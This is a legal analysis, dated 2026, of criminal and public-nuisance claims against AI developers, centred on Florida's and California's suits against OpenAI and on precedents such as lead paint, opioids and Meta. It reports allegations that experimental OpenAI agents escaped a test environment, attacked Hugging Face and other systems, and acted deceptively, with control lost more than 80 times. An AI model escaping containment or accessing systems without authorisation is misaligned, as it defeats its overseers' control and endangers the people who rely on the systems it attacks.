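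But ChatGPT is not a person, and Uthmeier would have to prove that OpenAI or one of its employees had the required intent. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, quoted in *Hayes v. State of Florida*, an accomplice must have "had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports his complaint that the questions should have led to a warning to the police and did not, which suggests carelessness rather than intent. If OpenAI did not notice the plot, it can't have intended to help with it.

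The evidence the state has demanded suggests a charge based on recklessness instead. Its subpoena asks for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, its rules for reporting crimes to the police, and charts of who managed what. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, think the state is looking for signs that the company knew of a risk, designed the product regardless and told the public something else. That would be good evidence that the company was reckless, but not that it wanted people killed. Lawyers interviewed for Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* also considered negligence or recklessness the most plausible charges. One of them, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, said a conviction would be difficult without internal documents showing that the company recognised the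 risks.

A charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence would not require prosecutors to prove that OpenAI wanted the killings, but they would still have to address the choice of the gunman, Ikner, to shoot. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted by Central Florida Public Media, expects any criminal case to be difficult. He also asks how far people want AI companies to monitor their conversations and guess who might commit a crime. A conviction for failing to spot Ikner would encourage every developer to do more of this monitoring and guessing.

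The investigation was still open on September 8, 2026, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Uthmeier had announced no charges against OpenAI by the end of that month. Ikner's trial will not begin until June 2027, according to Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026).

### A new law for Florida?

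On September 8 Uthmeier also proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The penalties would apply to any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including a business with practical control over the system's training or safety settings. Courts could impose fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, and could suspend the company's business in the state. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* notes that legislators will not consider a bill before their regular session in March unless a special session is called.

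The proposal suggests that Uthmeier doubts whether existing law is enough, although a prosecutor can want a clearer statute and still believe he would win under the old one. He could not use the new law for the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the event. Its effect on future cases would depend mostly on what the company must have known or intended, which his office has not specified. A bill that required an intent to help the criminal would leave prosecutors with the same problem they have now. If it required only that a chatbot had helped, a company could be guilty even if it had taken every reasonable precaution and nobody there knew about the user.

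## Public nuisance and its record in court

Public nuisance began as a crime and still is one in many states. But states now use it mostly in civil court, where they don't have to prove that anyone at a company was reckless. Young's *Unfriended* traces the doctrine to thirteenth-century England, where the first defendants were people who had blocked public roads. The Crown brought these cases because the obstruction wronged everyone who used the road. A private person could sue only if he had suffered an injury different from everyone else's. In the 1530s an English judge gave the example of a man riding down a highway at night who falls with his horse into a trench dug across it.

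Judges could also order a defendant to stop, and American states came to rely on such orders. In 1907 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled, without first securing a criminal conviction, to an injunction against two Tennessee copper companies whose fumes were killing forests and crops across the state line.

Most courts now start from section 821B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American injury law. It defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". An interference may be unreasonable if it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience; if a statute or regulation forbids the conduct; or if it is continuing or has lasting effects, and the defendant knows or should know that it significantly affects the public right.

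An early draft of the definition required a "criminal interference". Young recounts that William Prosser, who led the drafting, defended this wording against members who wanted to use nuisance law against polluters. Those members prevailed after he left. Under the final definition, a state can sue over conduct that is not a crime.

### Nuisance as a crime today

California has no general crime of reckless endangerment, and its nuisance law is the nearest substitute. Section 370 of the Penal Code covers anything "injurious to health" that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property by a neighbourhood or a considerable number of people. Section 372 makes it a misdemeanor to commit or maintain such a nuisance, normally punishable by up to six months in jail. A prosecutor could use these sections if an AI system shut down a city's water supply. They are a poor fit for a case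 based only on training a model, because the statute describes an interference that people are already suffering.

Section 823.01 of the Florida Statutes covers nuisances that "tend to" annoy the community, injure its health or corrupt its morals. The words "tend to" may extend the law to harm that has not happened yet, but the usual penalty is a fine of at most $500.

New York's public nuisance offence is the best fit for AI. Section 240.45 of the Penal Law makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly create or maintain a condition that endangers the safety or health of a considerable number of people. The conduct must be unlawful or "unreasonable under all the circumstances". A prosecutor would not have to prove depraved indifference, the element that makes the state's endangerment felony so hard to use against a company with a safety team. In the training case, the prosecutor would still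 need evidence that an unfinished model endangers people now. In the shooting case, the dangerous condition would have to be something like a practice of serving users whom reviewers had judged to be threats, since one conversation hardly counts as a condition. The breach case fails unless the agents put somebody's health or safety at risk.

Public nuisance crimes matter mainly for their effect on civil suits, since the maximum sentence in New York is three months in jail. If a developer's conduct is criminal, a state attorney general can argue much more easily that it is unreasonable.

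### What the state must prove in a civil suit

A public right is one that everyone holds in common, not a large number of private rights. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling against Meta, quotes the Restatement's illustration. Polluting a stream is not a public nuisance merely because it deprives fifty or a hundred landowners of water, but it becomes one if it kills the fish in a navigable river, where everyone had the right to fish. A thousand people whom a chatbot has separately given bad medical advice resemble the landowners, while the harm from an AI agent that disables a region's emergency phone lines is more like the loss of public fishing.

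The shooting case is harder to classify. In 2004, in Chicago's suit against gun makers, the Illinois Supreme Court doubted that the public has a right to be free from the threat that some people will misuse a legal product, and it gave cars, liquor and mobile phones as further examples. A chatbot's developer would cite that passage. The state could reply that public safety is on the Restatement's list, and that a mass shooting on a campus frightens far more people than it injures.

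Courts also disagree about whether a defendant must control the nuisance to be liable. In 2008 the Rhode Island Supreme Court threw out a verdict against makers of lead paint, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. California courts ask instead whether the defendant helped to create the nuisance. Even under Rhode Island's rule, a developer that runs its model on its own servers would have a weak defense, because it can change the model or cut off a user at any time. A developer that has published a model's weights can argue, like the paint makers, that it no longer controls the product.

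Many of the cases depend on whether a product that is legal to sell can be a nuisance. As Alexander (2025) notes in *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim*, the Institute has since published a third Restatement, which describes public nuisance as ill-suited to harm from products. Product liability law already covers such harm and has limits that nuisance law lacks, such as requiring proof that the product was defective. Without those limits, a state could sue fast-food makers over obesity. The best reply is that product liability compensates injured customers one at a time and has no good way to deal with a hazard that thousands of sales have left in a community, including among people who never bought the product.

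### Abatement and special injury

The usual remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance. A judge, not a jury, normally decides on abatement, and can order the defendant to do the work or to pay for it in advance. In one New Mexico case, a city whose sewage plant had contaminated the groundwater had to clean up its discharge and lay new water lines to the affected homes. Abatement covers only work still to be done, so a California government that sues on the public's behalf cannot recover money it has already spent on a cleanup. Abatement can still cost a company far more than ordinary damages, because the bill depends on the size of the problem and not on what any one victim lost.

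A private plaintiff who wants damages must still prove a special injury, meaning harm different in kind from everyone else's. Young gives the example of an oil spill that keeps the whole town off the beach and also deprives fishermen of their living. This rule would stop most people from suing a developer over the risk of extinction, because practically everyone shares that risk, but it doesn't apply to public officials who sue to end the nuisance. The state attorney general is therefore the natural plaintiff in the training case.

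### Stopping a nuisance before it happens

Unlike a criminal nuisance charge in California, a civil suit for an injunction does not have to wait for harm, under a doctrine called anticipatory nuisance. New Mexico's courts will restrain an activity if it is "highly probable" that it will lead to a nuisance. If the danger is "merely uncertain or contingent", they may make the plaintiff wait and sue for damages afterwards, which would not help if the danger is extinction.

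The most helpful precedent for a worried attorney general comes from Wilsonville, Illinois, where SCA Services buried toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine. The company had a state permit, and the waste had not yet hurt anyone in the village. Experts testified that the ground might sink and that the chemicals might leak or explode, and a judge ordered the company to close the site and dig everything up. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in 1981 because it thought such harm was highly probable.

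Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test too strict. He wrote that if the potential harm is severe enough, a court should act on a lower probability. On his view, a judge could stop a training run that had a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, even though that chance is not highly probable. The Colorado Supreme Court reasoned the same way about the reckless skier. The weakness of this reasoning in both cases is that almost any chance of human extinction might be enough.

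In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in 2010, partly because a speculative fear does not give anyone the right to sue in federal court. An attorney general in state court would not face exactly that obstacle, but the developer would certainly cite the case. The attorney general should answer that the physicists who built the collider considered it safe, whereas in the training case the company's own staff share the fear.

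Even a judge who accepts that the danger is real might order something less than a halt to training. The New Mexico judge refused to impose some restrictions on Meta because they would not have applied to its competitors. A developer could similarly argue that stopping its training run would only move the danger to another company. This argument is much weaker against an order to repair a leaky test environment.

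### Tobacco and lead paint

In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Many of the states alleged public nuisance as well as fraud and unfair competition. Courts hardly tested the nuisance theory, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed the state's nuisance claim in 1997 because he was unwilling to extend nuisance beyond its basis in real property. Texas settled on its other claims within months, and by the end of 1998 the leading companies had settled with every state. Because of the settlements, other plaintiffs came to believe that nuisance suits could work, although no court had found a tobacco company liable for public nuisance.

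The first big victory on appeal came in a lead paint case. A group of California cities and counties sued companies that had sold the paint in the first half of the twentieth century, and in 2014 a judge ordered three of them to pay $1.15 billion to remove it from homes. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld their liability because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous to children. Making the paint or failing to warn about it would not have been enough. The court also held that the trial judge could infer the companies' knowledge from what the industry knew at the time.

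The companies objected that many others had sold lead paint too. The court held that each company was liable if its promotion was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance. But it found no evidence of such promotion after 1950, so it limited the cleanup to houses built before 1951, which cut the cost by more than half.

*ConAgra* matters for AI because the leading American developers are based in California. If one of them knew a model was dangerous for some use and advertised it for that use anyway, the state would have a close precedent. The decision helps much less against a company that takes risks in its own laboratory but does no such advertising.

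### Opioids

In 2019 an Oklahoma judge found that Johnson & Johnson had marketed opioids misleadingly and ordered it to pay $465 million towards repairing the damage. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021, reasoning that selling a legal product rarely violates a public right, that the company did not control its pills after the sale, and that the company might otherwise remain liable forever. The finding of misleading marketing did not change the result, though it might well have decided the case in California.

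Two Ohio counties lost for a narrower reason. A jury had found that the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart helped create a nuisance by the way they dispensed opioids, and a federal judge had ordered them to pay about $650 million. In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products. Other legislatures could pass similar statutes, but the decision has little bearing on states without one.

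The city of Huntington and the surrounding county in West Virginia sued three drug distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, in 2017. A federal judge ruled for the distributors in 2022. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a drug can cause a public nuisance. The state court declined to answer in May 2025, citing disputed facts, according to the law firm Dechert. The Fourth Circuit therefore had to predict how the state court would have ruled. In October 2025 it decided that West Virginia law allows such claims and sent the case back, as JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025) reports. It also held that a judge can order distributors to fund efforts to remedy the nuisance, as Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) explains. The plaintiffs' proposed plan would cost $2.5 billion.

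Defence lawyers dislike the ruling. Abney and Kalas note in *The Fourth Circuit Supercharges Public Nuisance Litigation in West Virginia and Beyond* (2025) that most courts have been sceptical of such suits. Alexander cites the rule that federal judges should not create new state law without guidance from the state's highest court. That is a fair concern here, since West Virginia's highest court could have given guidance and did not.

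### Climate change

Climate plaintiffs first tried federal nuisance law. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states and New York City asked a federal court to cap the carbon dioxide emissions of five power companies. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating those emissions. The Court left open whether the plaintiffs could sue under state law.

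Cities and counties have since sued oil companies in state courts, usually focusing on deception rather than emissions. Honolulu alleges that the companies hid what they knew about climate change while promoting their fuels. Hawaii's Supreme Court let the suit proceed in 2023, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene in January 2025. In Colorado, the city and county of Boulder have sued Suncor and Exxon Mobil for public nuisance, trespass and conspiracy, among other claims. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled 5–2 in May 2025 that federal law does not bar the suit, according to ABA Journal's *Climate change suit alleging energy companies created public nuisance may proceed*.

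This time the US Supreme Court took the case. It heard argument on October 5, 2026, and its decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims survive (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The justices must decide whether federal law rules out state claims over the global effects of greenhouse gases, and whether they have the power to hear the case yet. CU Boulder Today (2026), in *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS*, predicts a ruling before next summer.

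These rulings concern whether a local court may judge conduct whose effects spread around the world, and none of them found an oil company liable. A developer accused of endangering humanity would also object that a local court can't judge such conduct. A broad victory for the oil companies could weaken an attorney general's case in the training example, but it would matter less in the shooting example, where the harm is local.

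### Social media

School districts have sued Meta, TikTok's owner and other companies, alleging that they disrupted education by addicting children to their apps. The districts modeled their suits on the litigation against the e-cigarette maker JUUL. A state judge in Los Angeles dismissed one group's claims in June 2024, but a federal judge in California let much of a larger case proceed that October. More than 310 school districts and local governments had joined the federal case. When Young wrote, no court had decided whether the companies had violated a public right that a school district could enforce. A school district may also count as a private plaintiff and have to prove a special injury.

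New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, took the state's claim against Meta to judgment. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled young users about the risks of Facebook and Instagram and had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The penalty was $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a separate trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance.

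Meta compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but may not shut it down. Judge Biedscheid used the comparison against the company, treating its platforms as the factory and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. Meta argued that its services were private, but he found that the harm had spread to schools, hospitals and the police. He relied on an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He considered Meta a substantial cause, although other companies had contributed. He took the jury's verdict as evidence that the company's conduct was unreasonable.

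Torrez had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). On August 6, 2026, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment, after cutting the state's plan from fifteen years to five and deducting a further amount for the part other companies played. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month on the two platforms and ordered Meta to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with them. Meta had said it was surprised that people used the chatbots in ways it did not intend, but the judge found that such misuse was to be expected. Lawyers suing AI companies will quote that finding.

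The judge refused to order changes to autoplay, endless scrolling or the recommendation algorithm, although he agreed that these features encourage compulsive use. Such orders might have violated the First Amendment or Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He also refused to appoint a monitor, because the state had not explained what the monitor would measure. An attorney general who asked a judge to make a company's AI "safe" would face the same problem, so the request would need to name particular tests and safeguards.

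Meta has said it will appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, argues that states should not use nuisance law to have judges redesign services that carry speech. Biedscheid tried to avoid this by leaving alone the features closest to content, but an appeals court may decide that he still went too far.

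### Why some suits won and others lost

The state mattered more to the outcome than the facts did. Johnson & Johnson's marketing and the paint companies' advertising were similar wrongs, but Oklahoma's judges thought nuisance law should not apply to disputes over products, and California's judges disagreed. A plaintiff who can choose between courts should therefore look first at how each state treats products. California's criminal law is favorable to AI developers, but its nuisance law puts them at risk.

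Where judges were open to public nuisance claims, the plaintiffs who did best had evidence that the company knew of the danger and misled people about it. That evidence was decisive in *ConAgra* and helped New Mexico a great deal. It also lets judges condemn a company's conduct without condemning the whole industry. New Mexico benefited too from Meta's control over its platforms, because Meta can change them at any time, whereas a drug maker can't recall pills that people have already swallowed.

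These factors favour the state in a case about a chatbot that a company still runs and has described as safer than it is. They don't help much in the training case if the company has been honest about the danger. A state could still argue, as in Wilsonville, that the risk itself is an unreasonable interference with public safety, but it would need evidence about the model as specific as the evidence about the landfill there.

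### Why companies settled anyway

Companies have paid far more in settlements than courts have ordered them to pay, including in industries that won important rulings.

| Defendants | Ruling on nuisance | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies | Dismissed in Texas, 1997 | About $15 billion to Texas; about $206 billion over 25 years to 46 other states |
| Three paint companies | Upheld in California, 2017 | $305 million |
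| Johnson & Johnson | Rejected in Oklahoma, 2021 | Up to $5 billion nationwide |
| CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | Rejected in Ohio, 2024 | About $13.8 billion nationwide, agreed in 2022 |
| Three opioid distributors | Rejected in West Virginia, 2022; revived in 2025 | Up to $21 billion nationwide |
| JUUL | Almost none on the merits | About $1.7 billion |
| Meta | Upheld by a trial judge in New Mexico, 2026 | $17 billion to 47 other states, on claims about addictive design and children's data |

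A victory in one state does not bind the courts of another, so a company that expects to win most of its cases may still prefer to settle if one loss could cost it billions. Johnson & Johnson went ahead with its national settlement three months after winning in Oklahoma, because thousands of other suits were still pending. The distributors defeated Huntington in July 2022 and within a month agreed to pay $400 million to other West Virginia communities.

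States also rarely rely on nuisance alone. Texas lost its nuisance claim against the tobacco companies but still had other claims. Meta settled in the second week of a trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. It had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely or impossible, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta agreed to set daily time limits for children and to stop notifications during school hours, so the states obtained some of the changes that Biedscheid had ordered in New Mexico.

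Plaintiffs also have reasons to settle. Huntington rejected the settlement that its neighbours accepted, and more than eight years after it sued, the most it had won was permission to return to the trial court. An attorney general who believes an AI system is about to cause a disaster could not wait that long and would have to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before trial.

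## The public nuisance suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has faced three public nuisance suits. A private citizen in Hawaii filed the first, which a federal judge dismissed in 2025. In the second, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge in September 2026 for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the third that November.

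### A private suit in Hawaii

Hunt, an AI safety advocate, sued to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company had safety measures in place. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Hunt alleged harm to the state's economy, culture and safety. The first of the five claims was public nuisance, three concerned defective design and missing warnings, and the other relied on the public trust doctrine, which makes a state responsible for protecting resources such as water and beaches for its people.

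On September 17, 2025, the judge dismissed the whole complaint because Hunt lacked standing, the personal stake that federal courts require of anyone who sues. A plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury or face one that is "certainly impending", a phrase from a 2013 Supreme Court decision against lawyers and journalists who feared, but could not prove, that the government was intercepting their communications. Hunt argued that expertise in AI safety created a personal stake, but the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in 1972, when it held that the Sierra Club could not challenge a planned ski resort merely because it had long worked to protect such places.

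The judge permanently rejected the public trust claim because the doctrine binds governments and OpenAI is a private company. The judge gave Hunt until October 8, 2025, to rewrite the other four claims. A better complaint would need to allege an injury specific to Hunt, such as an escaped agent stealing Hunt's personal data. That might justify damages, but it would hardly justify keeping every OpenAI product out of the state.

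The judge did not decide whether OpenAI's products are a nuisance, and state courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. Hawaii's rules are unusually permissive. In a 1982 case about trails to a beach, the state's Supreme Court stopped requiring people who sue over a public nuisance to show a special injury. They must still have suffered some actual injury, and fear of a future catastrophe probably would not count.

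### Florida's complaint

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier filed his *Complaint* (2026) in Highlands County on June 1 against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. Four of its ten counts are under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and five allege negligence, defective products or fraud. The last, Count X, alleges public nuisance.

Florida bases Count X on section 60.05 of its statutes, which lets the attorney general sue to stop a nuisance; section 823.01, the criminal provision with the $500 fine; and judge-made law. The state defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health", which is much looser than the Restatement's definition. Count X is only eleven paragraphs long because it relies on facts set out in the other nine counts. The harms it lists are self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction to AI and cognitive decline,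 particularly among teenagers.

Florida is asking the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, issue a permanent injunction, and award money to abate the nuisance. It also seeks damages and, under the trade practices law, up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it keeps updating ChatGPT to recognise emotional distress, calm dangerous conversations and guide people towards real help.

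Florida also alleges that Altman knew his technology might wipe out humanity. It quotes a 2015 interview in which he said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and his later remark that he keeps guns, gold and gas masks in case AI attacks. It alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the risk that AI might betray humanity, gave the team only 1% or 2%, and later dissolved it.

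The interview is weak evidence. Altman gave it months before OpenAI existed and seven years before ChatGPT, so it can't show what he knew about that product. The broken promise is more damaging because it concerns a precaution that OpenAI had considered necessary.

Florida makes its most direct allegation about extinction in Count VII, on defective design, where it has to show that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. It alleges that Altman and the company knew their product could cause "the extinction of humanity" and released it anyway. To win on that point, the state would have to explain how the chatbot Floridians use today could cause human extinction, since the danger Altman has described comes mostly from later, more powerful systems. Count X does not mention extinction.

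Florida's nuisance count has a good chance on the question of control, because OpenAI still runs ChatGPT itself. It is weaker on the public right, because most of the harms happen to one user at a time. OpenAI will compare those users to the landowners who each lose water from a stream. Florida's best reply is that the harm has spread to public services, an argument that worked against Meta in New Mexico. Florida alleges severe costs to the state and its communities, but it will need evidence as specific as the expert's estimate in New Mexico.

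Florida's own law may be a bigger obstacle. Section 60.05 refers to a definition that mostly covers buildings and other places, such as brothels, and a chatbot is not obviously a place. The state can also rely on judge-made nuisance law, but a Florida appeals court rejected a similar attempt in 2001, when Miami-Dade County sued gun makers and asked for an order making them redesign their guns. The court held that judges cannot enact regulations in the form of an injunction. The judge in Highlands County must follow that decision unless a higher court with authority over the county has ruled otherwise. Florida can answer the objection about control by pointing out that gun makers lose control of a gun when they sell it, whereas OpenAI still operates ChatGPT. The objection to judges acting as regulators would remain.

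### The motion to stop new models

The case went to federal court over the summer, and a federal judge sent it back to Highlands County in September. Florida had prepared for a dispute over jurisdiction by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. On September 28, the state filed its motion for a temporary injunction.

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has made many requests, including that the court keep minors off ChatGPT, restrict the chatbot's human-like manner (including its use of the first person), and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. The most ambitious request is that OpenAI develop no new models without independent safety guardrails. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would apply to Altman as well as the company.

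The motion's language is far stronger than the complaint's. Florida called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Florida also wrote that only "the grace of the Almighty" had so far kept the company's agents from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid.

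As evidence, Florida cited the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by AI models. But Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

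Florida also quoted Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and warned on joining of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Because he is now a director, OpenAI will find it harder to dismiss this warning, or the one he gave in Toronto two months later, as an outsider's opinion. But a director who gives his personal view does not necessarily speak for the company.

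To obtain a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff must normally show that it is likely to win the case, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. Extinction would clearly be irreparable. Florida's difficulty is showing that it is likely to win, because its motion and complaint describe different nuisances. The June complaint concerns the sale of an unsafe chatbot to Floridians, while the September motion concerns the development of stronger models, many of which no Floridian has used.

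OpenAI can argue that a judge should not grant an urgent order over a danger that the nuisance count leaves out. Florida could amend its complaint to add the danger, but it would have to explain how a training run outside Florida interferes with a public right inside it. Florida's best answer is that an escaped agent can attack any computer on the internet, including those that run the state's water plants. Florida would need evidence that OpenAI's agents could and might do this.

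Florida argues that OpenAI has already agreed to be restrained. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote, alluding to Odysseus, whose crew bound him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Altman had backed calls for a slowdown, and OpenAI had published an essay supporting enforced limits if they became necessary. The company replied that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

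That distinction is reasonable. A shopkeeper can support a law closing all shops on Sundays and still open on Sundays until it passes. But OpenAI has publicly supported outside limits on AI development, so it can hardly tell the judge that the danger is imaginary.

Shortly before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A judge could take the pause as a sign that an order would harm the company less than it might claim, since OpenAI had already decided that it could stop. The pause could also make an order seem less urgent, though Florida would answer that OpenAI can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. No reported ruling had granted the motion by early December 2026.

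### California's suit

Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court but, unlike Uthmeier, did not sue Altman.

The California Attorney General's case is about how OpenAI tests its models, not what ChatGPT tells people. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could act deceptively and destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that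 the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable".

Developers have good reason to test a model without its safeguards, because they need to know what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. But the barrier around the test is then the main protection for everyone outside, so a careful company would strengthen it. Bonta's theory does not require him to prove that OpenAI should never have built or tested such models.

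He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran and what counted as a loss of control, which might mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into a government database. Still, Bonta has better evidence than Hunt, who could offer only a fear of what might happen, because he can point to repeated failures that have already happened.

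The complaint rests on two laws. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets authorised public officials abate a public nuisance. Neighbouring sections define a public nuisance as something that, for example, injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and that affects a considerable number of people at the same time. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta uses it mainly to challenge as misleading OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring.

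He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If a judge instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court approved a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson, calculated from individual marketing communications about its pelvic mesh. The state could therefore collect far more for OpenAI's statements about its tests than for the tests themselves.

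### Does unsafe testing violate a public right?

Bonta can easily show control, because OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and owned the computers where the test began, and no user independently decided to attack anyone. If he can prove that OpenAI broke its own safety policies and continued after warnings, he also has a strong argument that its conduct was unreasonable.

The weak point is the need to show interference with a public right. A break-in at one company is a wrong against that company, and Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Bonta also says that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of code used in countless applications, popular information websites and foreign government systems that store health data. The code databases help his case most, because if an agent could have altered code that thousands of businesses install automatically, the danger would be shared, like poison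 in a public river. The foreign government systems help less, since a California court is mainly concerned with Californians.

He could also argue that the internet is a modern highway, and that an agent that makes it unsafe to connect a computer does the same kind of harm as someone who blocks a road. Judges may find the comparison attractive, but most of the internet consists of privately owned machines, and nobody has a public right to use Hugging Face's servers. The state would do better to show who depended on the attacked systems and what would have happened to those people if the systems had failed.

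OpenAI says Bonta has singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a weak defence to liability, because a company cannot excuse a nuisance by showing that others cause the same one. It could affect the remedy, however, as the same concern did in Meta's case. It may also help OpenAI argue that its conduct was reasonable, although industry custom does not settle that question.

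By early December 2026 the case was less than three weeks old, and OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports only Bonta's further remark that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety". Even if the suit never results in an order, it could soon produce information. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. As a plaintiff, he can now ask a judge to make the company hand over documents and make its employees testify.

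### Dangerous products and dangerous experiments

Florida and California are suing over different things, which affects their chances. Florida's complaint concerns a product, so it faces the familiar objection that such harm belongs to product liability law. California's complaint concerns a test that OpenAI ran on its own computers, in which agents that nobody had bought attacked Hugging Face. Product liability law does little for the victim of such a test. An unsafe test is closer to the polluting factories and waste dumps that judges have long treated as nuisances.

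On the other hand, Florida can point to people who have already been hurt, though it must prove that ChatGPT contributed to their injuries. California has evidence of intrusions and a serious risk, but nobody has been physically injured. Its case therefore depends more on judges' willingness to stop a danger before the worst harm occurs.

Courts faced a similar problem with gunpowder. In 1806 New York's Supreme Court held that keeping fifty barrels in a Brooklyn house was a nuisance only if the owners kept them carelessly. In 1851 Tennessee's Supreme Court held that a powder magazine in a crowded part of Nashville was a nuisance simply because of its location. California's suit fits the first approach, because Bonta objects to careless storage. Florida's motion is closer to the second, because Uthmeier wants development to stop until someone outside the company is satisfied.

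In the training case, the New York approach would require the state to identify something careless about the training, such as weak security around the model. A company that took every known precaution would win even if the remaining danger was large. Under the Tennessee approach, the size of the danger might be enough. But Florida would first have to persuade a judge that an unfinished model is dangerous, whereas the danger of gunpowder was already well known in Nashville.

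### What an abatement order could require

The scope of an abatement order depends on what the nuisance is. If it is ChatGPT's effect on teenagers, a judge could order changes to the chatbot and payments for treatment, as in New Mexico. If it is unsafe testing, a judge would most naturally order OpenAI to make the tests safe or stop running them. OpenAI might also have to pay for work that its agents have made necessary, such as searching other organisations' systems for anything the agents left behind. Abatement means ending development only if the nuisance is the development of powerful models itself.

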